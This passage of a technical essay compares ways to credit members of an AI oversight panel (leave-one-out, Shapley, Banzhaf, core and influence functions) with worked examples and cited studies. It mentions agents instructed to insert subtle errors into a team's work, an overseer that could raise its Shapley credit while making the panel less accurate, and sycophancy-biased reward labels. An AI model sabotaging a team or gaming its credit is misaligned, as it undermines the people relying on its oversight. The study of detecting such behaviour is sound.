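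The inflation forecasts also show that accuracy and contribution can differ. Among 76 people with at least ten forecasts, 15 scored below the uninformed baseline yet contributed positively on average, while 2 scored above it but contributed negatively. Keeping only forecasters above the baseline would have excluded all 15. Budescu and Chen suggest that these people relied on cues that were informative in some periods and misleading in others. But the 15 contributed only 0.04 points on average, compared with 0.17 for the 20 people who did well on both measures, so some of them may have been lucky.

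In both studies, contributions determined how much weight a forecast received but did not affect anyone's pay. The volunteers' only explicit incentive was a leaderboard based on participation and accuracy. The results support using contribution to find useful forecasters, but they don't show how people would behave if they earned more for contributing more. They might look harder for evidence that others had missed, or simply disagree more often.

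### Later tests

*Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) tested the model in a multiyear tournament on world events. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded the tournament. Volunteers were assigned to work alone or in teams, and some received training in probabilistic reasoning or, later, a team facilitator. *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues) reports the scores for people who answered at least 20 questions.

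| Year and group | Contribution weights | Accuracy weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, individuals, untrained | 94.08 | 90.69 | 87.98 |
| 2012–13, individuals, trained | 96.64 | 92.84 | 90.61 |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 95.20 | 93.40 | 90.77 |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 97.23 | 95.20 | 93.12 |
| 2013–14, individuals, untrained | 93.67 | 91.83 | 89.82 |
| 2013–14, individuals, trained | 93.33 | 92.38 | 90.67 |
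| 2013–14, teams, no facilitator | 95.77 | 95.67 | 95.30 |
| 2013–14, teams, with facilitator | 95.67 | 95.09 | 95.13 |

Contribution weights came first in all eight groups, but their lead over equal weights fell from at least four points in the first year to about half a point for teams in the second. Teammates who share information may also come to share errors, which leaves less to gain from weighting by contribution. But teams gained four points in the first year, so shared errors cannot fully explain the drop. The second-year teams also had less room to improve because they started from scores above 95.

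The slides also show how a designer might save money by using the 20 best contributors among the trained individuals, chosen with 25 practice questions. This group scored 95.29 at an estimated saving of 57%.

Results from other researchers are mixed. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) describes a contest in which Budescu and Chen's rule did best among the aggregation methods that used only the site's own bets. In *Wisdom of the crowd* (2018), Heisig had 181 people forecast 33 football matches and found that the rule had no significant advantage over equal weights, though the study may have been too small to detect one.

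Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) found the clearest failure when they tested the version that keeps only positive contributors and weights them equally, in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*. On the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to 2025, its average error was larger than the simple mean's for all three indicators, and it ranked seventh of eight methods each time.

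| Indicator | Error, positive contributors | Error, simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.111 | 1.098 |
| Change in unemployment | 2.615 | 1.763 |
| Inflation | 1.028 | 0.979 |

The large loss on unemployment came entirely from forecasts for the current quarter. For the next quarter, choosing positive contributors did slightly better than the simple mean. Su and colleagues think methods based on past performance suffered because forecasters kept joining and leaving the survey. But on forecasts of Walmart's sales, where the panel was fixed, choosing positive contributors did worse than the mean with five forecasting teams, about the same with ten, and slightly better with 15, 20 or 50.

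A much broader comparison suggests that the subject being forecast matters. For *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026), 129 research teams submitted ways of combining forecasts from 1,182 people. Algorithms that learned from past outcomes were more accurate in politics and climate, but the researchers found no such advantage in economics or sports. That fits Budescu and Chen's large gains in politics and their loss in economics. It also gives a designer reason to check, before using contributions to set weights, that those on one batch of oversight work predict those on the next.

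### How many items a credit needs

Even when an overseer's contribution is stable, measuring it can take many labelled items. Suppose removing an overseer turns 2.25% of the panel's verdicts from right to wrong and 1.75% from wrong to right. The overseer's true credit is the difference, 0.5 percentage points.

On any one item, the rater's effect is +1, −1 or 0. Its variance is 0.0225 + 0.0175 − 0.005², or about 0.04, so the standard error of the average over n items is 0.2/√n. For the credit to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.25 points, which requires

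n = 0.04 / 0.0025² = 6,400 items.

With 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.63 points, and this useful rater has about a one-in-five chance of getting a negative credit. Removing the rater changes only about 40 verdicts, roughly 23 for the worse and 17 for the better, so chance outcomes on a few items can reverse the result. With 6,400 items, the estimate is above two standard errors only half the time. The designer needs about 12,500 items to raise that to four times out of five.

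Scoring both panels on the same items already reduces the number of items that leave-one-out credit needs. If the designer tested the panels on separate sets instead, and both were about 80% accurate, each set would need around 51,000 items.

Large contributions are much easier to detect. In the yes-or-no panel that averages probabilities, C adds 9 points and never turns a right verdict into a wrong one. C's credit reaches two standard errors with about 40 items.

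Huang, Broomell and Golman report more encouraging results for contribution weights in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*. They developed a statistical test of whether a weighted average is reliably better than the simple mean and applied it to the European Central Bank's survey. Contribution weights became fairly reliable with about 40 past forecasts per person for unemployment and fewer than 32 for inflation.

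In simulations where the simple mean was actually better, the test still favoured contribution weights 41% of the time, although such cases were rare with large samples. Accurate credit also matters more for pay than for weights. An average can improve even if several people get the wrong weight, because their mistakes partly cancel, but a rater whose credit is wrong gets the wrong pay.

Another problem with refusing to pay negative amounts is that it rewards raters who contribute nothing. Suppose a second rater also changes 4% of verdicts, half for the better and half for the worse, and so adds nothing. With 1,000 items, this rater's measured credit is positive half the time and negative half the time. If the designer replaces negative credits with zero, the rater earns 0.25 points on average, which is more than 40% of the 0.58 points that the rater who really adds 0.5 points earns.

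### Why credits shrink in larger panels

Suppose all n raters are unbiased and equally accurate, with error variance s² and correlation ρ between each pair. Subtracting the error of the mean of n marks from that of n − 1 marks gives each rater a credit of

s² × (1 − ρ) / (n × (n − 1)).

In large panels, doubling the number of raters cuts each rater's credit to about a quarter. Each rater has less weight in the mean, and averaging the others' ratings already removes most of the error that averaging can remove.

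The measurement problem gets worse too. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the number of items needed for a credit to equal two standard errors can be calculated directly. With an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, close to the average that Kohli found among AI judges on one dataset, the figures are:

| Raters | Credit per rater | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1000 | about 100 |
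| 10 | 0.0067 | about 1,100 |
| 30 | 0.0007 | about 9,800 |

With independent errors, 30 raters would need only about 470 items. Shared errors make the problem much harder because they make the whole panel's score vary from item to item, which hides one rater's small effect.

An analysis in the Metaculus Journal found a similar pattern on Metaculus, a forecasting site with many users. Its author, an employee of the site, removed each user from each yes-or-no question and recalculated the crowd's forecast. More than 90% of these removals changed the crowd's squared error by 2% or less, and the effects were usually smaller on questions with more forecasters.

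Some forecasters changed the crowd's score for reasons that had little to do with insight. The site combines forecasts using a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and people who simply repeated the current median sometimes changed the score by more than 10%. The author thinks these repeated forecasts made the median slower to move later. Paying these people for their contribution would have rewarded them for an effect of how the site calculates its median.

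### Pooling and shrinkage

The most direct remedy is to pool more items before calculating credit. A rater who judges 640 labelled items a month reaches 6,400 in ten months. But the rest of the panel should stay much the same during that time, because a contribution to one panel may be worth little in another.

A designer can also group overseers who are nearly interchangeable, such as copies of one AI judge with different prompts, and remove them together. Removing A and B together gives the pair a credit of 0.911, while their separate credits add up to only 0.072. A larger effect is usually easier to measure, and the duplicates no longer hide each other's value. The designer then has to divide the group's credit among its members, and an equal split weakens each member's reason to work hard.

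Shrinkage instead moves each noisy estimate towards the average for all raters. If x is a rater's measured credit and m is the average credit, the adjusted credit is

m + B × (x − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the raters' true credits and σ is the standard error of the measurement. Suppose the average credit is 0.3 points, τ is 0.4 points, and one rater's measured credit is 1.5 points. With 1,000 items, σ is 0.63, so B is 0.29 and the adjusted credit is 0.64. With 6,400 items, B rises to 0.72 and the adjusted credit is 1.16. The designer can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the measured credits.

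The Metaculus data show why raters with short records need more shrinkage. Across all users, average effects on the crowd's squared error ranged from a reduction of 0.075 to an increase of 0.15. Among users who had forecast on at least 100 questions, they ranged only from a reduction of 0.0021 to an increase of 0.0016.

For new forecasters, Budescu and Chen suggest a simple blend of measured contribution and a constant, with the contribution given more weight as the forecaster's record grows. Heisig tried a similar approach, starting with equal weights and moving steadily to contribution weights over the first ten matches. This made the model usable from the start without reducing its accuracy.

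Su and colleagues' own method also uses shrinkage, pulling forecasters' weights towards values based on their past errors. It had the smallest average error on all three US economic indicators. But it gives less weight to forecasts far from the current average, which could be a serious drawback in oversight. When A and B make the same mistake and C catches it, C's mark gets less weight because it is far from the average.

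When credit determines pay, shrinkage reduces noise but also weakens the incentive to contribute. With B at 0.29, a rater who raises their true contribution by one point can expect to gain only 0.29 points of adjusted credit. Multiplying all payments by 3.5 would restore the incentive, but it would also restore the noise. More labelled items or a smaller panel would reduce the noise without weakening the incentive.

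## Shapley values and their cost

The leave-one-out credits of A, B and C add up to less than a third of the value that the three raters create together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that divides all of it. Imagine that the panel assembles one overseer at a time, and that each overseer gets credit for the change in the panel's score on joining. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over every order in which the panel could assemble. For overseer i in a panel of n,

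φᵢ = sum, over every coalition S without i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of overseers in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The same result comes from averaging i's marginal contribution over the coalitions of each size, and then averaging over the sizes.

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, list four conditions that no other rule meets together:

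- The credits add up to the full panel's value.
- Interchangeable overseers get equal credit.
- An overseer who never changes any coalition's score gets nothing.
- If the designer adds two value functions together, such as the scores on two batches of items, each overseer's credits add in the same way.

Leave-one-out credit meets every condition except the first.

### The three raters in every order

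The first rater to arrive gets credit for the whole difference between one rater and no panel, so the score of an empty panel now matters. Suppose the squared error without oversight is 4 instead of 2. Any coalition with at least one member is then worth 2 more than in the earlier table, and the full panel is worth 3.411.

| Order of arrival | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.000 | 0.050 | 0.361 |
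| A, C, B | 3.000 | 0.036 | 0.375 |
| B, A, C | 0.050 | 3.000 | 0.361 |
| B, C, A | 0.036 | 3.000 | 0.375 |
| C, A, B | 0.875 | 0.036 | 2.500 |
| C, B, A | 0.036 | 0.875 | 2.500 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.166 | 1.166 | 1.079 |

A and B now earn more than C, although C's leave-one-out credit, which is what it adds when joining last, was ten times theirs. Each rater also joins first in a third of the orders. A is more accurate than C, so it adds 3.000 when joining first, while C adds 2.500. That difference outweighs C's advantage when joining last.

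With the original default error of 2, A and B would get 0.500 each and C would get 0.412. Each additional unit of default error adds a third of a unit to everyone's credit, so the default never changes the ranking but does change the proportions. A gets 21% more credit than C with a default error of 2, and 8% more with a default error of 4.

### Should panels that never sit affect pay?

Most of these credits come from panels of one or two raters that the designer doesn't plan to use. The best argument for counting them is that all the money has to be paid out. In the yes-or-no panel that averages probabilities, leave-one-out credit gives nothing to the duplicates A and B and 9 points to C. If an empty panel guesses and is right half the time, the full panel is worth 29 points, and the Shapley values are 9 each for A and B and 11 for C. That seems fairer, since the panel needs at least one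 of A and B.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses Shapley values for this reason when training a language model. The method rewards a group of answers to the same question for covering different lines of reasoning. If two answers use the same line, each gets half of that line's value. Rewarding duplicates also gives people a reason to enter copies of the same judge.

Redundant overseers have some practical value too, because B matters when A is ill. But a designer can calculate that value directly. Suppose each of the three numerical raters misses 10% of items, independently. Averaged over who else is present, A's marginal contribution is

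0.81 × 0.036 + 0.09 × 0.050 + 0.09 × 0.875 + 0.01 × 3.000 ≈ 0.14.

The same calculation gives C a credit of 0.385. A's cover for absences is worth four times A's leave-one-out credit, but A still gets much less credit than C. Shapley values are the average result of this calculation when every absence rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and no real panel is that unreliable.

Counting imaginary panels can also reward overseers who add nothing. If the yes-or-no panel takes a majority vote, C can never change its verdict, but C still gets 4.2 of the panel's 20 points because C alone does better than a guess.

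Worse, an overseer can raise their Shapley value by making the real panel less accurate. Suppose C, in the numerical panel, starts to consult the source that A and B use. C's error variance falls from 1.5 to 1, but C's errors now have a covariance of 0.5 with each of theirs. The panel's squared error rises from 0.589 to 0.756. C's leave-one-out credit falls from 0.361 to 0.194, but C's Shapley value rises from 1.079 to 1.148 because C is now more accurate alone. Shapley values are therefore safer for dividing a budget after the work is done than for guiding how overseers work.

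### Choosing members by Shapley value

Shapley values are also a poor guide to which raters to keep. If a designer can afford only two of the three raters and chooses the two with the highest Shapley values, they will keep A and B. That is the worst pair, with an error of 0.950, compared with 0.625 for either pair that includes C.

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem when they used Shapley values to choose training data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that the method did much better than random selection in some experiments and no better in others. It shows that, without assumptions about the structure of the value function, the method can do no better than random guessing.

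Very different panels can have the same Shapley values, as Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* Nine overseers have 511 non-empty coalitions, each with its own score, and the calculation reduces those scores to nine numbers. Two members with equal values may have the same strength or complementary ones, and adding up their values doesn't reveal which.

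Their remedy is to calculate Shapley values separately for each test item, and then choose a set by giving members diminishing credit for being good at the same items. They also note earlier findings that ordinary Shapley values work well when some of the data are bad, or when the members' contributions hardly interact. By the same reasoning, a designer might use ordinary Shapley values to find a rater who marks at random, but not to choose among good raters whose strengths overlap.

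### What each rule costs to compute

Nine overseers form 512 coalitions, including the empty one. The cost of scoring them depends mostly on the aggregator. For 1,000 items, the work is:

| Aggregator | Leave-one-out | 20 sampled orders | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or majority vote of stored outputs | 10,000 votes or means | up to 180,000 | 512,000 |
| Judge model that reads the comments | 10,000 calls | up to 180,000 | 512,000 |
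| Reward model trained on the labels | 10 training runs | up to 180 | 511 |

If the votes are stored, even the full calculation takes little compute, since a laptop can count half a million small votes in seconds. Exact Shapley values for Kohli's panel of nine judges would need no further calls to any model. Each extra overseer doubles the number of coalitions, but 20 overseers still form only about a million.

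If a judge model has to read each coalition's comments, scoring nine overseers takes 10 calls per item for leave-one-out credit and 512 for the full Shapley calculation. Sampling twenty orders takes up to 180 calls, because each order adds the overseers one by one. At one cent a call, 1,000 items cost $100 for leave-one-out credit, $5,120 for the full calculation and up to $1,800 for the sample. Banzhaf values and the core, two alternatives to Shapley values, also use all 512 coalitions unless the designer samples.

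The cost rises again when overseers respond to one another, because each coalition then needs its own discussion. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose replaying the original discussion up to the first turn of a missing agent and generating only the rest afresh. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea. (It also claims that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing under Shapley credit, which is true of leave-one-out credit but not of Shapley values, as A and B show.)

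Computing Shapley values takes the most computation when the raters' labels train a reward model, because every coalition of raters has its own training data and so needs its own training run. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) avoid training a model for every coalition when using methods such as DPO and IPO, which train a language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. They train one model on each source of labels and record how much that training raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer. For any coalition, they add its members' changes to the starting model's log-probability. With nine sources, this takes nine training runs instead of 511, and it ranks the answers correctly if training is perfect.

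Real training is not perfect, so Tamine and colleagues compared the reconstruction with models that they actually trained on three, six or nine sources. Across four base models, the discrepancy was never more than twice the difference between training runs that varied only in their random seed. However, their sources were nine parts of a public dataset rather than individual raters, and the method can only score existing answers. It cannot show what a coalition's model would have written. (Influence, which estimates the effect of a small change in weight, can make do with a single trained model.)

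### Sampling orders

To sample, the designer draws a random order, adds the overseers one at a time, records the gain from each, and averages each overseer's gains over many orders. The credits are right on average, and they still add up exactly to the group's total gain because the gains do so within each order. The standard error of an overseer's credit is the standard deviation of that overseer's gains across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

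The gains vary widely because joining first is worth much more than joining last. Three raters can join in only six orders, so sampling is unnecessary here, but the example shows how large the sampling error can be. With 21 random orders, the standard error of the difference between A's and C's values is 0.42, about five times the difference itself.

A better method is to draw one order and use all its rotations, such as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, so that every overseer joins equally often in each position. Seven sets of three rotations also make 21 orders but reduce the standard error to 0.05.

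When the panel's score is an average over items, the designer can save many more calls by drawing a new order for every item. Shapley's fourth condition guarantees that the average over items is still correct. With nine overseers, each item then takes 10 calls, one for the empty panel and one as each overseer joins, which is no more than leave-one-out credit takes. Since one overseer can change at most one verdict per item, the standard error with 1,000 items is at most 3.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a very helpful or harmful overseer but not to rank similar ones. Drawing more orders per item would reduce the error only up to a point, because some of it comes from having only 1,000 items.

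### An exact formula for vetoes

For some panels, Shapley values can be found without sampling or a long calculation. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (October 2026), Asgari, Ying and colleagues derived exact Shapley values for checklists in which an AI judge answers yes-or-no questions about an output and a single no fails it. The same mathematics applies to a panel in which any overseer can veto an answer.

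If k checks fail an output, each of them gets 1/k of the credit and all other checks get nothing. This is because, when the checks are added in random order, the verdict flips at the first of the k failing checks, and each of those k is equally likely to come first.

Suppose one flawed report fails check 1 only, a second fails checks 1 and 2, and a third fails checks 2, 3 and 4. Check 1 earns 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, check 2 earns 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83, and checks 3 and 4 earn 0.33 each. The total is 3, the number of flawed reports caught. If a correct report fails check 4 and no other check, check 4 gets one unit of blame. The calculation takes one pass through the stored answers.

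Asgari and colleagues used leave-one-out credit, rather than these shared credits, to decide which checks to delete. They protected any check that was the only one to catch some flawed output. In the example, check 1 is the only one whose deletion would let a flawed report through. The distinction mattered when they had Claude models revise checklists without seeing any labels. The models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 were the only check to catch some flawed report and only 2 had failed a correct one.

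The formula assumes that the answer to each check does not depend on which other checks are on the list. That was roughly true for the AI judge, which changed 2.1–3.5% of its answers when the list was longer or shorter, compared with 0–3.2% when it repeated the same task. It would not be true of human overseers who see one another's vetoes. A check for a rare flaw also gets no credit until the labelled outputs include that flaw. In each environment, only one labelled report could show the value of an open-ended check for omissions. The researchers held that report out for testing, so their rule based on credit and blame allowed the check to be deleted.

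### Variants for noise, groups and stability

Tian and colleagues describe a wider family of rules, called semivalues, that average marginal contributions with different weights on coalitions of different sizes. Shapley values give every size equal weight. Leave-one-out credit is a semivalue that puts all the weight on the full panel. Other rules outside this family change which orders count, or replace the averaging with a test of whether any group has reason to complain. For the three raters, with a default error of 4, the results are:

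| Rule | A and B, each | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.036 | 0.361 | 0.433 |
| Shapley | 1.166 | 1.079 | 3.411 |
| Banzhaf | 0.990 | 0.903 | 2.883 |
| Owen, with A and B as a group | 0.990 | 1.431 | 3.411 |
| Least core | 1.304 | 0.804 | 3.411 |

Banzhaf values give every coalition equal weight, which is the same as assuming that each of the other overseers is absent half the time. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed them for valuing training data in 2023 as a more robust alternative to Shapley values. They are more robust because they spread the weight over many scores, so random errors cancel.

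Suppose each of the 512 coalition scores for nine overseers has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, perhaps because the judge model's answers vary between runs. The standard error of an overseer's credit is then 1.41 points for leave-one-out, 0.24 for Shapley and 0.09 for Banzhaf. But errors from wrong reference labels or too few items affect many coalitions at once, so averaging over coalitions does not cancel them in the same way. Banzhaf values also do not add up to the panel's value, so they are less convenient for dividing a budget.

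Owen values address the overpayment of redundant overseers. The designer declares that A and B belong to one group, and the calculation uses only the orders in which members of a group arrive together. C can then no longer arrive between A and B. C's credit rises to 1.431, above A's and B's, and the total still equals the panel's value. However, the designer has to know which overseers belong together, and pay now depends on how the designer groups them.

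Another approach, the core, aims to keep people from leaving. A division of the panel's value is in the core if every group receives at least what it would be worth by itself. The three raters have no such division, because A and B are each worth 3 alone and there is only 3.411 to share. Harris, Prasad and Trockman say in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (ICML 2026) that there is usually no such division. They instead use the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. For the three raters, it favours A and B even more than Shapley values do, and leaves each rater 1.70 short of what they would be worth alone.

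Harris and colleagues tested the idea on web documents that an AI model used to answer questions. Evaluating each coalition of documents took two model calls, one to answer from those documents alone and one to grade the answer. For 32 documents, the standard sampling method used 8,192 calls. On one dataset, searching for groups with a shortfall reached a similar result with about 2,200 calls. Even then, some groups received about 0.64 less than they were worth alone, on a scale where all the documents together were worth 1.

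The core makes the most sense when contributors can withdraw as a group and sell their work elsewhere, as publishers might. Raters usually cannot take a panel's decisions with them. So A's value as a lone rater is a poor measure of A's bargaining power if the designer can easily hire B.

### Shapley credit in teams of language models

Researchers who want Shapley credit for language models often calculate something that takes less computation. Feng and colleagues define a model's value to a team as its Shapley value, but their main study uses leave-one-out credit because Shapley values require another run of the whole system for every coalition. To compare the two, they calculated both for four small models on four datasets with four ways of working together. Leave-one-out credit was a rough substitute at best, with a correlation of 0.66 for the size of the credits but only 0.42 for the ranking.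 Leave-one-out credits were nearly always lower, since the remaining models could make up for the missing one.

The main study covered five pools of models, twelve collaboration methods and twelve datasets. In 12 of 15 combinations of pool and method type, a model's own score had no statistically significant relationship with its leave-one-out credit. In the other three, the correlation was at most 0.29.

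Feng and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to be useful to three larger models, which they kept fixed. Leave-one-out credit would subtract the score the three achieve without Qwen from the full team's score. But Feng and colleagues' training method compares several attempts at the same question, so the subtraction cancels out, and they could simply reward the team's score. Across eight tasks, this raised the team's score by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the collaboration method. Rewarding Qwen's own accuracy usually helped the team too, but in one case it raised Qwen's score by 6.2 points and lowered the team's by 3.6.

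*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planning agent and the worker agents that carry out its plan. SHARP credits each worker with the team's result minus the result when that worker's output is masked. This is leave-one-out credit, not a Shapley value, despite the "Shapley" in the method's full name. SHARP averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, against 30.8 for the best method that gave all agents the same reward. Part of that gain may come from SHARP's separate reward for valid tool use.

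Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, went further and in some cases replaced the calculation with a model's estimate. Their system gives each agent a credibility score, which rises when the agent contributes to a good answer and falls when it contributes to a bad one. If the agents work separately and a formula combines their answers, the system measures contributions by Shapley value. If the agents talk to one another, or a language model combines their answers, calculating Shapley values would take too much computation, so an AI judge reads the discussion and estimates each agent's share.

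In one test, three of five agents were told to insert subtle errors. Credibility scores raised the team's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%, even though these agents talked to one another and so relied on the judge's estimates. The judge's task may have been fairly easy, however, since it mainly involved telling saboteurs from honest agents.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) got worse results from a harder test in *Agents that Matter*. They asked AI judges to predict how a team would do without certain agents, then ran the team without them. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the judges expected success where the smaller team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. In teams with a central coordinator, the judges still ranked the coalitions fairly well, with correlations of 0.67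 to 0.80. When the workers could also talk to one another, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.14.

The judges' estimates used about a fifth as many tokens as running the reduced teams. But Lu and colleagues also found that leave-one-out credit, based on real removals, was as good at identifying the most important agents as methods that test many coalitions, and took between a half and a twelfth of the computation. A designer without enough compute for Shapley values would do better to remove each overseer once than to ask a model to estimate the effect of removing them.

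## Influence: credit from small changes in weight

When hundreds of overseers label the training data for a reward model, even removing each one once takes a lot of computation, because the model must be retrained every time. A designer can avoid this retraining by calculating each overseer's influence, which is how fast the panel's error would change if the designer gave that overseer slightly more weight.

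The weighted mean shows how it works. Write wᵢ for the weight of rater i, W for the sum of the weights, and Σᵢⱼ for the covariance between the errors of raters i and j (when i and j are the same rater, this is the variance). If the raters are unbiased, the panel's squared error is

E = (sum over all i and j of wᵢ × wⱼ × Σᵢⱼ) / W².

With a weight of 1 each, A, B and C have the familiar error of 0.589.

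Now raise wᵢ slightly. The top of the fraction grows at a rate of 2 × (sum over j of wⱼ × Σᵢⱼ), and the bottom grows at a rate of 2W. The quotient rule combines the two, and reversing the sign makes an improvement count as positive:

credit of i = (2/W) × (E − cᵢ), where cᵢ = (sum over j of wⱼ × Σᵢⱼ) / W.

Here cᵢ is the covariance between the rater's error and the error of the panel's mean. A rater earns positive credit if cᵢ is less than the variance of the panel's error, which is 0.589 here. For A, cᵢ is (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.633, so the credit is −0.030. B gets the same credit. For C, cᵢ is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so the credit is +0.059.

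A's credit is negative, yet dismissing A would make the panel worse:

| A's weight (B and C stay at 1) | Panel's squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.589 |
| 0.64 | 0.583 |
| 0.35 | 0.589 |
| 0 | 0.625 |

The panel gives too much weight to the view that A and B share, so reducing A's weight helps at first. Below a weight of about 0.64, the panel starts to lose more from A's reduced contribution than it gains from the better balance. The derivative applies only at the top row of the table, where it shows which way to change A's weight.

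### Credits that sum to zero

Doubling every weight leaves a weighted mean unchanged, so the credits, each multiplied by its rater's weight, always sum to zero. If one rater has positive credit, another must have negative credit, however good the panel is. In a panel of equally accurate raters with equal correlations, every rater gets zero credit.

The best weights for A, B and C are 0.306, 0.306 and 0.388, which lower the error to 0.582. At those weights no small change helps, so all three credits are zero. But removing C would still raise the error to 0.950, and removing A would raise it to 0.600 even if the designer chose the best weights for B and C. The better the weights, the less the credits reveal about what anyone is worth. Influence is a good guide to adjusting weights and a poor measure of an overseer's total contribution. (The hedge fund Numerai has nonetheless paid forecasters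 on a gradient of this kind.)

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019) ran into the same problem in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, when they designed payments for people who supply training data. The average influence of the data points was zero, so they added a second-order term, which accounts for how the rate changes as the weight changes.

For a panel of n equally accurate and equally correlated raters, that correction recovers ((n − 1)/n)² of the leave-one-out credit, which is 81% with ten raters and 93% with thirty. With three raters, removing one is too large a change for the correction to be accurate. The corrected estimates are −0.004 for A and 0.200 for C, while the true leave-one-out credits are 0.036 and 0.361.

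### Labels that train a reward model

A reward model scores each response and learns from raters' comparisons of pairs of responses. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the first response. If the first response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88%. The loss on a label is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the rater's choice, so in this example it is 0.13 if the rater chose the first response and 2.13 if the rater chose the second.

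The designer also needs a validation set, a separate set of trusted comparisons. The influence of label i on the validation loss is

influence of i = − gᵥᵀ × H⁻¹ × gᵢ.

- gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on label i, a list of how fast that loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases.
- H is the Hessian of the total training loss, a table of its curvature. Where the curvature is high, the other labels hold the parameters firmly in place. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of H, and reversing the sign, gives the distance the parameters would move per unit of extra weight on label i.
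- gᵥ is the gradient of the validation loss. It converts that movement into a change in validation loss.

Unlike a positive credit above, a positive influence is bad, because it means that extra weight on the label raises the validation loss.

The simplest example is the mean, a model with one parameter. Suppose the marks are 5, 6 and 10, as before, for an answer that deserves a 6. The mean m is 7, the training loss is the sum of the squared gaps between m and the marks, and H is 6. For the mark of 10, gᵢ is 2 × (7 − 10) = −6. The validation loss is (m − 6)², so gᵥ is 2. The influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−6) = +2, which is harmful. The mark of 5 has an influence of −1.33 and the mark of 6 has −0.67. The overseer who was right gets half as much credit as the one who marked too low, because the mean is too high and a 5 lowers it more than a 6 does.

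With a real reward model, H can be far too large to store, let alone invert. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their training method adjusted only a small share of the parameters, but that share was still 42 million, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

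Min and colleagues used the DataInf approximation, which replaces the inverse with an average of simpler matrices, one per label, so the calculation only requires multiplying gradients together. Because 100,000 gradients would fill about 16 terabytes, they compressed each one by shuffling its entries, giving each entry a random sign, and adding the entries up in 65,536 bins. This reduces the storage to 24 gigabytes and keeps the products between gradients nearly the same. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the influences then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. The two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.93.

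### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence can expose biased labelling. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a second set of 15,000, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that flattered or agreed with the user more. They then trained a reward model on each set and ranked the labels by influence.

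Influence ranked a reversed label above an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. Four other scoring methods, based on the reward model's confidence or on distance from the validation examples, did so between 53% and 62% of the time. At the same rate of false alarms, influence also caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3 points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

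These figures are good enough for ranking labels but too weak to justify docking anyone's pay. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, the detector also has to flag about a third of the untouched ones, so only about one flag in seven would be a reversed label. The study also doesn't compare the detector with an obvious alternative. Every reversed label favoured the longer response, so a designer who already suspected length bias could check the labels where the longer response won first.

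Some of the false alarms may have been real mistakes, because the original labels were not perfect. In a further test, Min and colleagues left the original labels unchanged and picked out the 100 that looked most harmful. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the examples without seeing these labels. For length, the judges disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55, compared with 33. Influence is therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck. But the judges agreed with 38 of the 100 labels flagged for length, so reversing flagged labels automatically would introduce many errors.

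The researchers next tried reversing labels automatically on the data with the planted length bias. After they reversed the 9.84% of labels with the highest influence and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation comparisons where people preferred the shorter response, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% where people preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy rose from about 47% to 49%, and a model trained on the original labels also scored about 49%. These overall figures are all below the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining therefore shifted the model toward shorter responses much more than it improved its overall accuracy.

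### The validation set decides who helps

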